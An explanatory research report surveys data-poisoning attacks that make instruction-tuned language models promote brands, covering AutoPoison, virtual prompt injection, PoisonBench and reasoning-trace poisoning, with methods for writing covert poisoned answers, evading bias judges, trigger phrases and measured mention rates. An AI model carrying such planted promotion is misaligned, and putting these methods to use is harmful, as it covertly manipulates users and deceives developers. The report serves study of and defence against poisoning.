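# Data poisoning that makes instruction-tuned language models promote brands and products

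## What does it mean to poison a model so that it promotes a brand?

Data poisoning means planting examples in a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. An attacker may poison a chatbot simply to advertise a brand. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues (2023) trained a language model on a dataset in which some of the answers mentioned McDonald's, then asked it for three ideas for a fun dinner party. Its first idea was a "McDonald's-themed" party where guests dress up as their favourite McDonald's characters. The question did not hint at fast food or contain a code word. When the researchers asked for some of Sweden's most famous companies, the model listed McDonald's first, ahead of Ikea and Volvo.

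Researchers call this content injection, which means poisoning a model so that its answers contain a chosen name, phrase or link. The dinner-party answer still follows the instruction, so a user can hardly tell that someone has tampered with the model, as Shu and colleagues observe.

### Why instruction tuning is exposed

Developers train a language model in stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across trillions of tokens of text. After pre-training, the model still follows instructions badly, so developers train it further on a much smaller set of example instructions with answers until it responds as an assistant. This second stage is called instruction tuning.

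Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, give the quantity that this training minimises. For a prompt p and a reply r it is

ℓ(f, p, r) = − Σᵢ log f(rᵢ | p, r₁ … rᵢ₋₁)

where rᵢ is the i-th token of the reply and f is the probability that the model assigns to that token, given the prompt and the reply so far. The sum runs over the reply alone. Training makes the tokens of the reply more probable after that prompt and does nothing to make the prompt itself more probable. An attacker who wants a brand name in future answers thus has to put it into the replies, and can leave the prompts exactly as they were.

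Instruction tuning needs little data. Shu and colleagues cite projects that reached good performance with on the order of 10,000 conversations, and they call this a double-edged sword. A company can easily change how its model behaves, but so can anyone who gets a modest number of bad examples into its dataset.

### The terms

A *poisoned pair* consists of an instruction and an answer that responds to it but also carries content the attacker chose. Poisoning a clean pair (p, r) keeps the instruction and replaces the answer, which gives (p, r′). Shu and colleagues used a separate language model, which they call the oracle model, to write the replacement answers.

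Shu and colleagues also required every poisoned pair to be *clean-label*. The term comes from attacks on classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories, where it means that each altered example still has the label a human would judge correct (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025, *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models*). An open-ended question has no single correct label, so Shu and colleagues instead required the answer to be grammatical, meaningful and responsive to the instruction. Chaudhari and colleagues give an example of a model's output that fits this description. A customer writes that a product's thin glass broke and cut her feet, and the model's summary of the review reports the fault correctly, then suggests looking for alternatives on "Gibble Shopping". The requirement concerns form and relevance more than truth. A list of Swedish companies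 with McDonald's at the top is grammatical and responsive, even though McDonald's is not Swedish.

The *poison fraction* is the share of all tuning examples that are poisoned. Chaudhari and colleagues write the contaminated data as a mixture, p·D_poison + (1 − p)·D_clean, where p now stands for the poison fraction rather than the prompt and is far below 1. Shu and colleagues tuned their models on 52,000 examples, so a fraction of 1% meant 520 poisoned examples, and the largest fraction they tried, 10%, meant 5,200. Readers need the count as well as the percentage because datasets differ in size. Chaudhari and colleagues used 25 poisoned examples at a fraction of 0.25%, which implies a set of 10,000; in a set of 52,000, the same fraction would be 130 examples.

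There is some dispute about whether the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) argue that it does in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They tuned the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests only when a secret phrase followed them. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed how often the attack worked.

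Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found cases in which clean data even helps the attacker. In one, a copy of the model Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, produced 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German, and a model tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users to the training data, 72% of the model's answers to prompts mentioning Michael were in German.

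Neither finding applies directly to the attack in this report. Both depend on a trigger, and when Clarke and colleagues removed the name Michael from the poisoned examples, the effect disappeared. Dilution should also matter more when the poison has no trigger. Clean examples that lack the secret phrase don't contradict what the model has learned about it, whereas in a promotional attack on ordinary questions, every clean answer shows the model how to reply without naming the brand.

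An attack is *triggerless* when the poisoned behaviour appears on ordinary inputs, without a secret word to set it off. Fendley and colleagues call this an "identity trigger". In their notation, the attacker normally inserts a trigger by applying a function T to the input. In a triggerless attack, T(x) = x, so the input stays as the user wrote it.

Finally, the *mention rate* is the share of test answers that contain the target name at least once. Papers also call it keyphrase occurrence, keyword occurrence or adversarial response rate. Shu and colleagues computed it on 15,011 instructions from a separate, human-written collection, so one percentage point represents about 150 answers. The measure is crude because it counts an answer only once even if it names the brand five times, and it ignores sentiment. When asked for an unpopular opinion, their poisoned model answered that McDonald's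 "is a terrible fast food chain", which still counts as a mention. A clean model may also mention a famous brand occasionally, so the poisoned model's rate should be compared with the clean model's.

### What the attacker can do, and how the data gets in

A threat model describes what an attacker knows and can do. Here, the attacker can only get some examples into the tuning data. Shu and colleagues assume the attacker has no access to the victim's model and no control over it during or after training. Chaudhari and colleagues specify that the attacker adds the poison only once and does not know the model's architecture or training settings. Such an attacker cannot test the examples on the target model and adjust them, and can find out whether they worked only after the developer releases the model.

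These powers are weak, and how seriously to take the attack depends on how easily someone could acquire them. Chaudhari and colleagues place their attacker among contractors. Companies often buy tuning data from outside vendors, who hire contractors or crowdworkers. Thousands of people may contribute to a dataset remotely with little supervision, and an attacker could pay a few of them. Reviewers cannot read every contribution closely, and a contractor whose answer names a brand can defend it as a creative choice. Chaudhari and colleagues call the scenario "very realistic", but they support this only by reasoning about how companies buy data. Souly and colleagues also mention infiltrated contractors as a route, but add that its practical feasibility has been studied less than that of poisoning the public web.

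An attacker doesn't need to bribe anyone when annotation is crowdsourced anonymously, and Shu and colleagues point to projects where volunteers sign up without giving their names. Public datasets can also be open to outsiders. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) note in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that anyone can submit tasks to the academic collection Super-NaturalInstructions, and that Google's FLAN-PaLM drew on more than a thousand open-source datasets. A developer who merges that many datasets takes in whatever their contributors put there. NIST, the US standards institute, lists instruction tuning among the stages open to poisoning in its taxonomy of attacks on AI (NIST (2025)) because developers may deliberately source the data from a large number of people.

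Wan and colleagues note that poisoned data can also enter through the prompts that customers type into a company's own interface and that the company keeps for training. This channel looks less useful for promotion because the brand has to appear in the answer, and a customer who supplies only prompts does not write the answers.

Training data can be poisoned without a dishonest annotator when a model generates it. Many developers now have an existing model write the answers; the 52,000 pairs in the McDonald's experiments came from GPT-4. If the model writing the answers is poisoned, its promotion of the brand enters the next model's training set, as Chaudhari and colleagues found when they trained smaller models on a poisoned model's answers.

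### Attacks that look similar

Most research on poisoning concerns backdoors, in which the bad behaviour appears only under a specific condition, usually a trigger phrase in the prompt. Souly and colleagues point out that typical evaluations can miss a backdoor because the testers do not know the phrase. Promotion without a trigger may reach any user, but testers may also find it if they ask enough ordinary questions.

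An advertiser could also use a trigger. Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, attached one to the prompt when they studied the injection of a named entity for "political or commercial propaganda". They put the poison into preference data, where each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one.

Other ways of making a model recommend something don't change its training. NIST classifies attacks by what the attacker controls. In poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker controls a web page or document that the system reads during use, such as a shop's page with a hidden instruction to recommend the shop. The instruction can affect only conversations in which the system fetches the page. In a direct prompting attack, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the chat. Poisoning changes the model's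 weights, the numbers set during training, so the brand can appear in a conversation with someone who has never visited the advertiser's site.

A model's owner can also insert adverts, and Shu and colleagues acknowledge that owners could use the same technique to do so. An owner who advertises openly tells users about the adverts, whereas a developer whose data someone else has poisoned does not know that the model is advertising.

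### Where the idea came from

The idea of a model that slants its output for a paying client predates the McDonald's experiment. In 2022, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov described "model spinning", in which trigger words make a model produce biased text, and warned of "propaganda-as-a-service". But their attacker controls the whole training process, which is far more control than a contractor who contributes a few hundred examples would have.

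Wan and colleagues gave the attacker the weaker position and targeted instruction tuning. They tested T5 language models with 770 million to 11 billion parameters, and their attacker wanted the model to fail whenever a chosen phrase appeared. In one set of experiments, the attacker wanted the model to classify negative texts as positive if they contained "James Bond". With 100 mislabelled examples in the training data, the model misclassified 92.8% of such texts from tasks it had not been trained on, compared with 55.6% when the 100 examples were correctly labelled. The attack also worked with "Apple iPhone", which is close to what a commercial attacker would want, though the model's judgement shifts only when the user's text already mentions the phone.

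In a second set of experiments, Wan and colleagues targeted every kind of task at once by training models to repeat the trigger phrase as their whole answer. Given an input containing the phrase, the poisoned model often produced something else, and its outputs averaged about two characters, compared with 28 for the correct answers. On inputs without the phrase, it performed as well as a clean model. The researchers' warning that larger models are easier to poison fits the first set of experiments better than the second, in which the 11-billion-parameter model lost 25.0 points of accuracy and the 770-million-parameter model lost 36.9.

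Shu and colleagues, who describe that paper as concurrent with their own, instead wanted a model that still answers well but works a brand into its answers, since a model that breaks down at the mention of a name is of little use to an advertiser. They also dropped the trigger phrase and the mislabelled examples. Their models were small even for 2023, with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, but researchers have since pursued the same goal with newer kinds of system. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) describes a poisoned reasoning model (one that writes out intermediate steps before it answers) that recommends the service NordVPN in a reply about employers monitoring work laptops. It learned to do this from poisoned examples about organic chemistry.

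## How are the poisoned training examples made?

The attacker needs answers that name the brand and still read like good answers. A large tuning set can require hundreds or thousands of them. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* described AutoPoison, Shu and colleagues' method for having a language model write them all.

### One pair, from start to finish

The attacker starts with an ordinary instruction-tuning dataset. Suppose one of its instructions asks how to keep two children busy on a rainy Saturday, and the answer recommends board games and a museum. The attacker adds a request to the instruction, asking for an answer that includes "McDonald's". The oracle model receives the combined text and suggests board games, the museum, and lunch at McDonald's on the way home. The attacker then removes the added request and pairs the new answer with the original instruction. Someone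 reading the dataset would see an ordinary question with a sensible answer.

The oracle O answers the extended instruction p⁺ with r′ = O(p⁺), but the dataset pairs this response with the original instruction p, as (p, r′).

Deleting the request hides the attacker's intent, because no other text in the process states it. The order to advertise appears only in p⁺, so a reviewer who reads (p, r′) sees an answer that happens to mention a restaurant. Shu and colleagues argue that such pairs are hard to filter out for someone who doesn't know the request.

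Deleting the request to name McDonald's from the prompt also teaches the model to name it after ordinary questions. If the request stayed, the model would learn to name McDonald's when told to, which any competent model already does.

Another reason Shu and colleagues give for using a model to write the poisoned answers is that text from one language model tends to be predictable to another. Training can therefore make those answers more likely without changing much else in the victim model's behavior.

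The researchers picked 5,200 of the dataset's 52,000 instructions at random and had OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo write a poisoned answer to each. To poison a given fraction of the dataset, they used as many of these answers as they needed and kept the original answers to the other instructions. At 1%, for instance, they used 520 poisoned answers and kept the original answers to the other 4,680 instructions they had picked. Every version of the dataset therefore contained the same 52,000 instructions.

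Shu and colleagues used the same form of request to promote McDonald's, an Italian restaurant, a fictional business called "Snake Emporium" and a YouTube link. With a different request, the same pipeline produced answers that refuse harmless questions and give plausible excuses.

### The hand-crafted alternative

An attacker could also edit the existing answers instead of using the oracle. Shu and colleagues did this as a baseline, inserting the phrase "at McDonald's" at a random position in each original answer. The method needs no language model and leaves nearly all of a good answer intact, but the random placement can produce sentences like "The museum opens at McDonald's at ten."

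Both methods drew on the same pool of 5,200 instructions, so comparing them tests the effect of how the answers were written. The hand-crafted answers were closer to the originals but less fluent by the researchers' measure, and they affected the trained model less.

One likely reason is that a randomly placed phrase gives the model no regular pattern to learn. The oracle has to find a reason to mention the brand in each answer, and a model trained on those answers can learn to do the same. When asked what a REST API is (a common way for programs to exchange data over the web), one poisoned model explained the term and added that many companies use REST APIs, "including McDonald's".

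### How good does the oracle have to be?

Shu and colleagues repeated the brand attack with Llama-2-chat-13B as the oracle in place of GPT-3.5-turbo, a commercial model that users accessed through OpenAI's servers. Meta's Llama model was much smaller and anyone could download it, yet the attack had a comparable effect. They compared the two oracles in only one setting, using a victim model with 1.3 billion parameters and 5% of its data poisoned (2,600 examples). The result shows that a weaker oracle can be good enough, but the choice of oracle may still matter in other settings.

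The result suggests that the examples are cheap to write. An attacker who runs a downloaded model pays no fee per answer, leaves no record of the requests with a provider, and doesn't risk a provider changing the model midway. According to the code repository for *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, its poisoned examples date from April 2023, and later versions of GPT-3.5-turbo may not reproduce them.

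*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing poisoning attacks on newer models, likewise calls the cost of preparing the examples negligible next to that of training a model. The victim pays for the training anyway. The attack used only ten poisoned examples, few enough for a person to write the answers without an oracle. Getting the examples into somebody's dataset is harder for the attacker.

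Shu and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle doesn't always follow its instructions. Some of its answers may leave the brand out or present it badly, and the researchers suggest that filtering these out would make the attack stronger. Their poison fractions are therefore best read as upper limits, since a set of 520 poisoned examples may contain somewhat fewer that promote the brand as intended.

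Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o write the poisoned answers, with up to three attempts at each, and kept only attempts that contained the chosen content the required number of times and had the right length. The content was a year, an animal, a place or a person's name rather than a brand. They found that five mentions per example worked roughly twice as well as one.

### Which instructions to poison

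The attacker must also choose which questions to answer with an advert. Shu and colleagues sampled theirs at random because they wanted the brand to appear everywhere. Chaudhari and colleagues invented a company called Gibble and compared promoting it broadly with promoting it in only one kind of task.

Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned 50 examples from many kinds of task for broad promotion. This assumes that the attacker has seen a small sample of the questions developers will ask the model. For confined promotion they poisoned 25 examples, all requests to summarise a product review, so the attacker needs to know about only that task. Confined promotion reaches fewer users, but testers who try the model on other tasks will see nothing odd. The researchers argue that concentrating the poison also gives a stronger effect with fewer examples.

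Their experiment made the attack easier by keeping the clean and poisoned examples in separate tasks. The clean part of the training set covered 20 kinds of task, and the poisoned instructions came from a separate group that the researchers had set aside for a later stage, so the model saw no honest review summaries alongside the 25 that advertised Gibble. Sun and colleagues built their benchmark the same way, with 1,000 clean examples from 20 tasks and ten poisoned ones from a task outside them. Someone poisoning a real general-purpose dataset could not count on this separation, because the dataset may well contain plenty of clean summaries, and each would teach the model to summarise without advertising. Shu and colleagues tested this harder condition, with clean and poisoned answers to the same general mix of instructions.

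An advert is also easier to hide in some tasks than in others. Sun and colleagues poisoned requests for poems and stories, where an extra name looks natural, and avoided multiple-choice and mathematical questions, where it would stand out. An attacker who wants broad promotion has less freedom to choose tasks. Chaudhari and colleagues included true-or-false questions, and the results can be clumsy. One question concerned a man named Quinn who nearly faints at the blood on his hands. A small model that had learned from the poisoned model's answers replied "True", which was all the question required, and then recommended "Gibble Lens" as a fun way to learn about germs.

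### Hidden instructions on chosen topics

An attacker can also select instructions by subject instead of by type of task. Yan, Yadav and colleagues developed this variant at about the same time as AutoPoison, in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection* (2023). The attacker picks a topic and an instruction that the model should secretly follow whenever the topic comes up. Yan and colleagues call this instruction the virtual prompt, because it never appears in what the user types. The poisoned model should answer a question on the chosen topic as though the user had added the virtual prompt to the end of it, and should answer every other question normally.

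Yan and colleagues made their examples in nearly the same way as AutoPoison. A stronger model answers each question with the virtual prompt attached, and the attacker stores the answer with the question alone. But they used new questions, which ChatGPT wrote about the chosen topic, such as a request to analyse Joe Biden's health care plan. They then replaced an equal number of clean examples with the poisoned ones. A user triggers the behaviour by asking about the topic, without needing a secret word.

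For one of their topics, OpenAI, the researchers poisoned 520 of the 52,000 examples used to tune Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, so that it would speak badly of the company. A clean Alpaca gave negative answers to 6.0% of 200 questions about OpenAI, and to 21.0% when the researchers added an instruction to speak badly of the company to each question. The poisoned model gave negative answers to 72.0% without being shown the instruction. The much more capable model that had written its training answers gave negative answers to 76.5% when shown the instruction. Alpaca thus followed the hidden instruction far more reliably than the visible one, probably because it was poor at following instructions in general but had been trained on 520 demonstrations of this one.

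A firm would more likely pay for praise of itself, but the attack had less room to increase praise because the clean model was already positive about OpenAI in 82.0% of its answers. Poisoning raised this to 97.0%.

Yan and colleagues also tested AutoPoison on the same goals and found it weaker. It brought the share of negative answers about OpenAI to 34.5%, and it never succeeded in getting a fixed line of code inserted into Python programs, which their own method did 39.6% of the time. The difference reflects the choice of questions more than the quality of the answers. In the AutoPoison runs, the researchers attached the hidden instruction to randomly chosen questions, most of which presumably had nothing to do with OpenAI or Python, so the oracle had little opportunity to demonstrate the behaviour. Random questions suit an attacker who wants a brand named in all sorts of answers, but they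 work poorly for changing how a model answers questions about a single subject.

In their code experiment, even models poisoned with their own method learned to insert the line of code less readily than they learned to change the tone of answers. The researchers suggest that the line was hard to learn because it could appear at different places in a program and had nothing to do with the question. In the hand-crafted baseline, the phrase "at McDonald's" is also inserted at random places and has nothing to do with the question.

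Yan and colleagues point out that deleting the hidden instruction leaves an answer that doesn't quite match its question, because part of the answer responds to the deleted words. A judge who rates how well each answer serves its question may therefore give the poisoned pairs lower scores, even without knowing what the attacker wanted.

### Revising the adverts

Chaudhari and colleagues tried to reduce that mismatch by using two language models to revise the answer in each Gibble advert. Gemma2-27B wrote an answer that did the task and included the promotion. Qwen2-14B then checked the answer for signs of bias, scored how noticeable they were and explained the score. Gemma2-27B used the explanation to revise its answer, and the process repeated for several rounds. The researchers took the idea from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained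 to distinguish them from real ones.

On 75 instructions, answers written in a single attempt had an average bias score of 2.8 out of 10, and ten rounds of revision lowered it to 1.6. This is a modest improvement, and the single-attempt adverts were already rated as inconspicuous. A language model assigned the scores, and the model writing the answers had revised them using feedback from this kind of judge, so a human reader might see less of a difference. Both models were free to download, so the extra rounds required little from the attacker beyond computing time.

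Sun and colleagues divided the work in the same way. Gemma-2-9B scored how naturally each insertion fitted, and the most natural of the acceptable attempts went into the dataset. When the insertion was a fixed word, however, they printed it in capitals in the training examples, which made it harder to conceal. A reader who saw "GUATEMALA" in the middle of a poem might well wonder why it was there.

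### Moving the advert out of the answer

All of these methods put the advert in the answer, where a careful reader can find it. In *Thought-Transfer*, the attacker instead changes only the written-out reasoning in a reasoning model's training examples. The question is unchanged and the final answer stays correct, so checking the answers against a key will reveal no errors.

Making these examples takes one more step than AutoPoison. The attacker first has a reasoning model answer questions on a chosen subject, such as online privacy, with instructions to recommend the product. The attacker then combines the model's reasoning with the reasoning from an unrelated example, such as a chemistry problem. Joining the two end to end changes the subject abruptly and makes the text much longer. A language model can instead merge them, for instance by comparing the choice of reagents that protect a reaction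 with the use of a VPN (a service that encrypts a user's internet traffic) to protect research data. The merged text still reaches the right answer to the chemistry problem, and the product appears only in the reasoning, which often runs to thousands of tokens per example in popular reasoning datasets.

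## How often does the model name the brand when 1 to 10 per cent of its data is poisoned?

In the 2023 McDonald's experiment, even the most heavily poisoned models named the brand in fewer than 8% of their answers. Later experiments produced far higher rates, some above 90%, but in those the attacker used a trigger phrase or controlled the training.

### The McDonald's experiment

For *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu and colleagues tuned OPT models, a family of open models from Meta, with 350 million, 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters. They poisoned 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the 52,000 training examples, or between 520 and 5,200 examples. For comparison, they trained a matching set of models on the hand-crafted poison. Each model went through its training data three times in batches of 128, so an average batch contained about 1.3 poisoned examples at 1% and about 13 at 10%.

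The researchers then measured each model's mention rate on the 15,011 test instructions, whose mix of tasks differs from that of the training data. A model therefore could not reach a high mention rate just by repeating memorised adverts.

Shu and colleagues plotted the rates without listing the values, so readers can only estimate them from the axes. The mention rate rose with the poison fraction, and AutoPoison raised it more than the hand-crafted method did. No model reached 8% at any fraction, and the 1.3-billion-parameter model stayed below 3.5% even with 5,200 poisoned examples. The hand-crafted poison had so little effect that in one comparison the researchers used raw counts instead of percentages to make the difference from clean models visible.

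They also repeated the attack with three random selections of poisoned examples, at fractions from 1% to 5% (520 to 2,600 examples), to check how much the result depended on the selection. On average, the model named the brand in roughly 20 to 80 answers, depending on the fraction. If the model answered the whole test set, that is between 0.1% and 0.5% of its answers. The paper does not state which size of model they used.

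The poisoned models in this experiment did not steer every conversation towards hamburgers, but even these low rates may be useful to an attacker. If a chatbot answered ten million questions a day and named a brand in 0.5% of them, it would produce 50,000 mentions.

### Why the rate can stay below the poison fraction

One might expect a model that saw the brand in 10% of its training answers to name it in about 10% of its own. The training objective gives some support to this guess. Shu and colleagues chose the poisoned instructions at random, so every kind of instruction had the same chance p of coming with a poisoned answer. The training loss is lowest when the model gives each answer r to an instruction q the probability with which that answer follows such instructions in the data:

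f(r | q) = p · P_poison(r | q) + (1 − p) · P_clean(r | q)

P_poison describes the oracle model's answers, and P_clean describes the original ones. Suppose a share m of the poisoned answers and a share c of the clean answers name the brand. A model that fitted the data perfectly and sampled its answers from f would name the brand at a rate of pm + (1 − p)c, which is roughly p because m is close to 1 and c is close to 0.

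The models in the experiment used greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. A remark about McDonald's that has a one in ten chance will therefore almost never appear. The model names the brand only where the text so far makes it the most likely next word, for instance after "many companies, including". Shu and colleagues used greedy decoding because OPT's developers had done so, and they do not discuss how it affects the mention rate. Commercial chatbots usually choose tokens at random, weighted by probability, so a poisoned model might advertise more often in use than it did in this test.

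An attacker who also trains the model can make it name the brand much more often with the same examples. *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) describes an attack that used the 5,200 McDonald's answers from the earlier experiment. The resulting models named McDonald's in up to 74.7% of their answers to 1,500 instructions from the same test collection. The adverts appear only after a user quantizes the model, which stores its weights at lower numerical precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. The poisoned answers were the same, so the difference must lie mostly in the models and in how the attacker trained them, neither of which a contractor who slips examples into someone else's dataset can control.

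### Larger models and newer models

The larger OPT models named McDonald's more often. Shu and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' stronger ability to generalise, which lets them learn more from the same examples, including the poisoned ones.

The same paper contains evidence against treating this as a general rule. When the researchers poisoned the OPT models to refuse harmless requests, the middle-sized model learned the behaviour fastest. Among three models of nearly equal size, Llama-7B and OPT-6.7B named McDonald's about equally often at poison fractions up to 5% (2,600 examples), while Llama-2-7B named it less often. Shu and colleagues point out that Llama 2 was the most recent of the three, but this is weak evidence that newer models resist poisoning better, since Llama 2 differs from the others in many ways besides its age.

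### Famous names, invented names and links

Shu and colleagues also compared McDonald's with three other targets. The first was an Italian restaurant, "Ristorante Pecorino", whose name rarely appears in pre-training text but has a meaning that a model can infer. The second was "Snake Emporium", an invented name whose meaning is unclear. The third was a YouTube link, which counted only if the model reproduced it character for character.

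AutoPoison increased mentions of all four targets. Snake Emporium, the invented business, was mentioned most often but still appeared in fewer than 300 answers, or under 2% of the test set.

The researchers do not explain why an invented name has the advantage. Pre-training may have already taught the model where McDonald's usually appears, so the poisoned data has to overcome that whenever the question isn't about food. An invented name has no usual context, and everything the model learns about it comes from the attacker. If this is right, the attack works best for an unknown company.

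The link's success is more surprising, because a single wrong character would have broken it. A model with 1.3 billion parameters, tuned with 2,600 poisoned examples, offered the link as a guide to what is on the ballot in Wisconsin, as a video about planning a first date in San Francisco, and as a recipe for Chantilly cream. When asked for Rihanna's first album, it put the link in brackets after her name. The link was to a single video, but the model had learned to present it as whatever the user was looking for, which would be useful to a spammer. The model also listed the three ingredients of Chantilly cream as milk, sugar and sugar, an error that might have made a user doubt the answer.

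### A mention is not a promotion

The mention rate ignores sentiment, so the "terrible fast food chain" answer counts as a success for the attacker. Shu and colleagues print eight answers that name McDonald's, and perhaps only three of them would please an advertiser. One is the answer about the themed dinner party. Another describes a *Calvin and Hobbes* comic strip in which Calvin argues that McDonald's is a great place to eat at a reasonable price. The third suggests a quick bite at McDonald's to tourists visiting hot-spring villages in Japan.

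Two of the answers put the brand in a bad light. One mentions a terrible fast food chain, and the other, written for a user who asked for bad ideas, proposes a cologne that smells of Egg McMuffin and bacon. The rest mention McDonald's without recommending it. They present it as a Swedish company, as a user of REST APIs and, in an explanation of data storage for a five-year-old, as a place to take one's computer. The researchers picked these answers as illustrations, so they don't show how common each kind is. But a model that mentions a brand in 3% of its answers may recommend it in far fewer.

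In their review of poisoning attacks, Fendley and colleagues distinguish "concrete tasks", which are fixed operations on the output such as inserting a particular word, from "meta-tasks", which are conditions the output has to satisfy, such as containing an insult. The mention rate measures success at a concrete task, but the advertiser's goal of making the reader think better of the brand is a meta-task. Researchers have reason to count mentions instead, because a short program can search 15,011 answers for "McDonald's" without error, whereas judging whether an answer recommends a restaurant takes a person or another language model, and either can be wrong. Yan and colleagues did measure tone when they poisoned Alpaca's answers about OpenAI, but they had only 200 questions to judge.

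The mention rate can also understate what an advertiser gains. It averages over all kinds of instructions, and Shu and colleagues do not break it down by subject. A model that names McDonald's in 3% of all its answers might name it in half of its answers about where to eat, which would matter most to an advertiser. The rate also excludes answers that praise "the golden arches" without naming the company.

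### Higher rates, with a trigger

*PoisonBench* reports rates for a wider and newer range of models. Fu and colleagues tried to make each of 22 models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. Their training data had 160,800 conversations, each with a preferred and a rejected final answer, and they poisoned 3% of these, about 4,800. In each poisoned conversation, the user's message ended with the trigger "What do you think?", and GPT-4o-mini had slightly revised the preferred answer to include the chosen name.

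The models had already gone through clean instruction tuning. The researchers now trained them on the poisoned data with direct preference optimisation, a method that makes the preferred answer more probable relative to the rejected one. They defined attack success as

AS = f_trigger − f_clean

where f_trigger is the poisoned model's mention rate on messages with the trigger and f_clean is the mention rate of a model trained the same way on clean data. Subtracting f_clean removes the mentions that would have occurred anyway. It does not solve the problem of hostile or neutral mentions, which still count.

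The table gives attack success in *PoisonBench* for nine of the models, in percentage points.

| Model | Tesla | Starbucks | Average of all four names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-9B | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 4.3 | 94.9 | 66.9 |
| Llama-2-13B | 11.1 | 25.2 | 12.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5.6 | 14.3 | 42.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4 | 22.5 | 18.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 3.8 | 77.7 | 31.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 77.4 | 72.1 | 78.3 |
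| Qwen-2.5-32B | 66.5 | 54.4 | 54.0 |
| Qwen-1.5-14B | 64.8 | 97.5 | 81.9 |

The same poison had almost no effect on one model but affected most of another's answers. Size does not explain the difference. The average for Qwen-2.5 rises from 31.0 points at 7 billion parameters to 78.3 at 14 billion, then falls to 54.0 at 32 billion. For Llama 2, it falls steeply between 7 and 13 billion. The pattern that Shu and colleagues saw in three OPT models therefore does not hold in general.

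Newer models do somewhat better within a family. Among the Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the average drops with each release. Llama-2-7B resisted the McDonald's attack better than two models of its size, but it named Starbucks in about 95% of its answers to messages with the trigger. So a model that withstands one kind of poisoning may not withstand another.

Attack success also varied by name, averaging about 34 points for Starbucks and 16 for Tesla across all 22 models. Fu and colleagues suggest that this may depend on how often clean models mention each name. The training data offers little support for that, since only 56 of the 160,800 preferred answers mentioned Tesla before the poisoning, and only 38 mentioned Starbucks.

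The wording of the trigger made an even larger difference. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" produced 5.6 points and "please" 6.7, but "energy saving mode" produced 93.6 and "SUDO" 96.6. Fu and colleagues observe that phrases that don't fit the conversation tend to work best. Such phrases mark the poisoned examples clearly, while a word like "please" also occurs in many clean ones. In a triggerless attack, nothing in the prompt marks the poisoned examples, so it makes sense that the McDonald's rates were low.

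When the trigger was absent, most of the poisoned models mentioned the chosen name about as often as clean ones, usually within two percentage points. The exception was Llama-2-13B, whose mention rate differed from the clean model's by 16 points for Starbucks and 9 for Tesla. Clean models have little reason to mention either company, so the change was almost certainly an increase. The model had learned to promote Starbucks to people who never typed the trigger, far more often than the 3% of poisoned conversations would suggest. Preference optimisation rewards the gap between two answers instead of matching the frequencies in the data, so the estimate that the mention rate should be roughly p does not apply to it. Fu and colleagues wanted a hidden backdoor, so for them this was a failure of concealment, though an advertiser might welcome the extra mentions.

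Frequent mentions also made some models less useful. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the models' answers with the original preferred answers in the dataset. An unpoisoned Qwen-1.5-14B won 58% of the comparisons on helpfulness, but it won only 34% after the Starbucks attack and 26% after the Trump attack. Phi-2, a small model on which the attack hardly worked, did not get worse. The fluency and relevance of the answers also barely changed in the McDonald's experiment, but those models rarely advertised, so fewer answers could be affected.

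### How quickly the rate rises

Fu and colleagues also varied the poison fraction from 0.01% (16 conversations) to 5% (about 8,000). They found that the logarithm of the mention rate f rises in a straight line with the fraction r. For Tesla and Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

log f = 143.37 r − 7.41

With natural logarithms and r written as a proportion, this formula gives a mention rate of 0.3% when the attacker poisons 1% of the data (1,608 conversations), 1.1% at 2%, 4.5% at 3% and 79% at 5%. Each additional percentage point of poison multiplies the rate by about four.

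For this pair of name and model, the formula from Fu and colleagues gives very little increase in the mention rate at small fractions and most of the increase at the largest ones. This is nearly the opposite of their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can change a model's behaviour substantially. The formula is only a rough description, however. The one for Trump and the same model, log f = 182.83 r − 4.85, gives an impossible mention rate of 189% at a fraction of 3%. These formulas are therefore not a reliable way to predict mention rates at fractions that the researchers did not test.

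### Does the share matter, or the number?

Shu and colleagues kept the training set at 52,000 examples throughout, so the number of poisoned examples and their share rose together. Their experiment therefore can't show which of the two drives the mention rate. The difference matters to an attacker, because 520 poisoned examples make up 1% of a set of 52,000 but only 0.1% of a set ten times as large.

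Souly and colleagues designed their experiments, mostly in pre-training, to separate the effect of the number of poisoned documents from the effect of their share of the data. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text to teach the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. With 250, it worked about as well on the largest models as on the smallest, even though the largest were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text and the poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of their training data.

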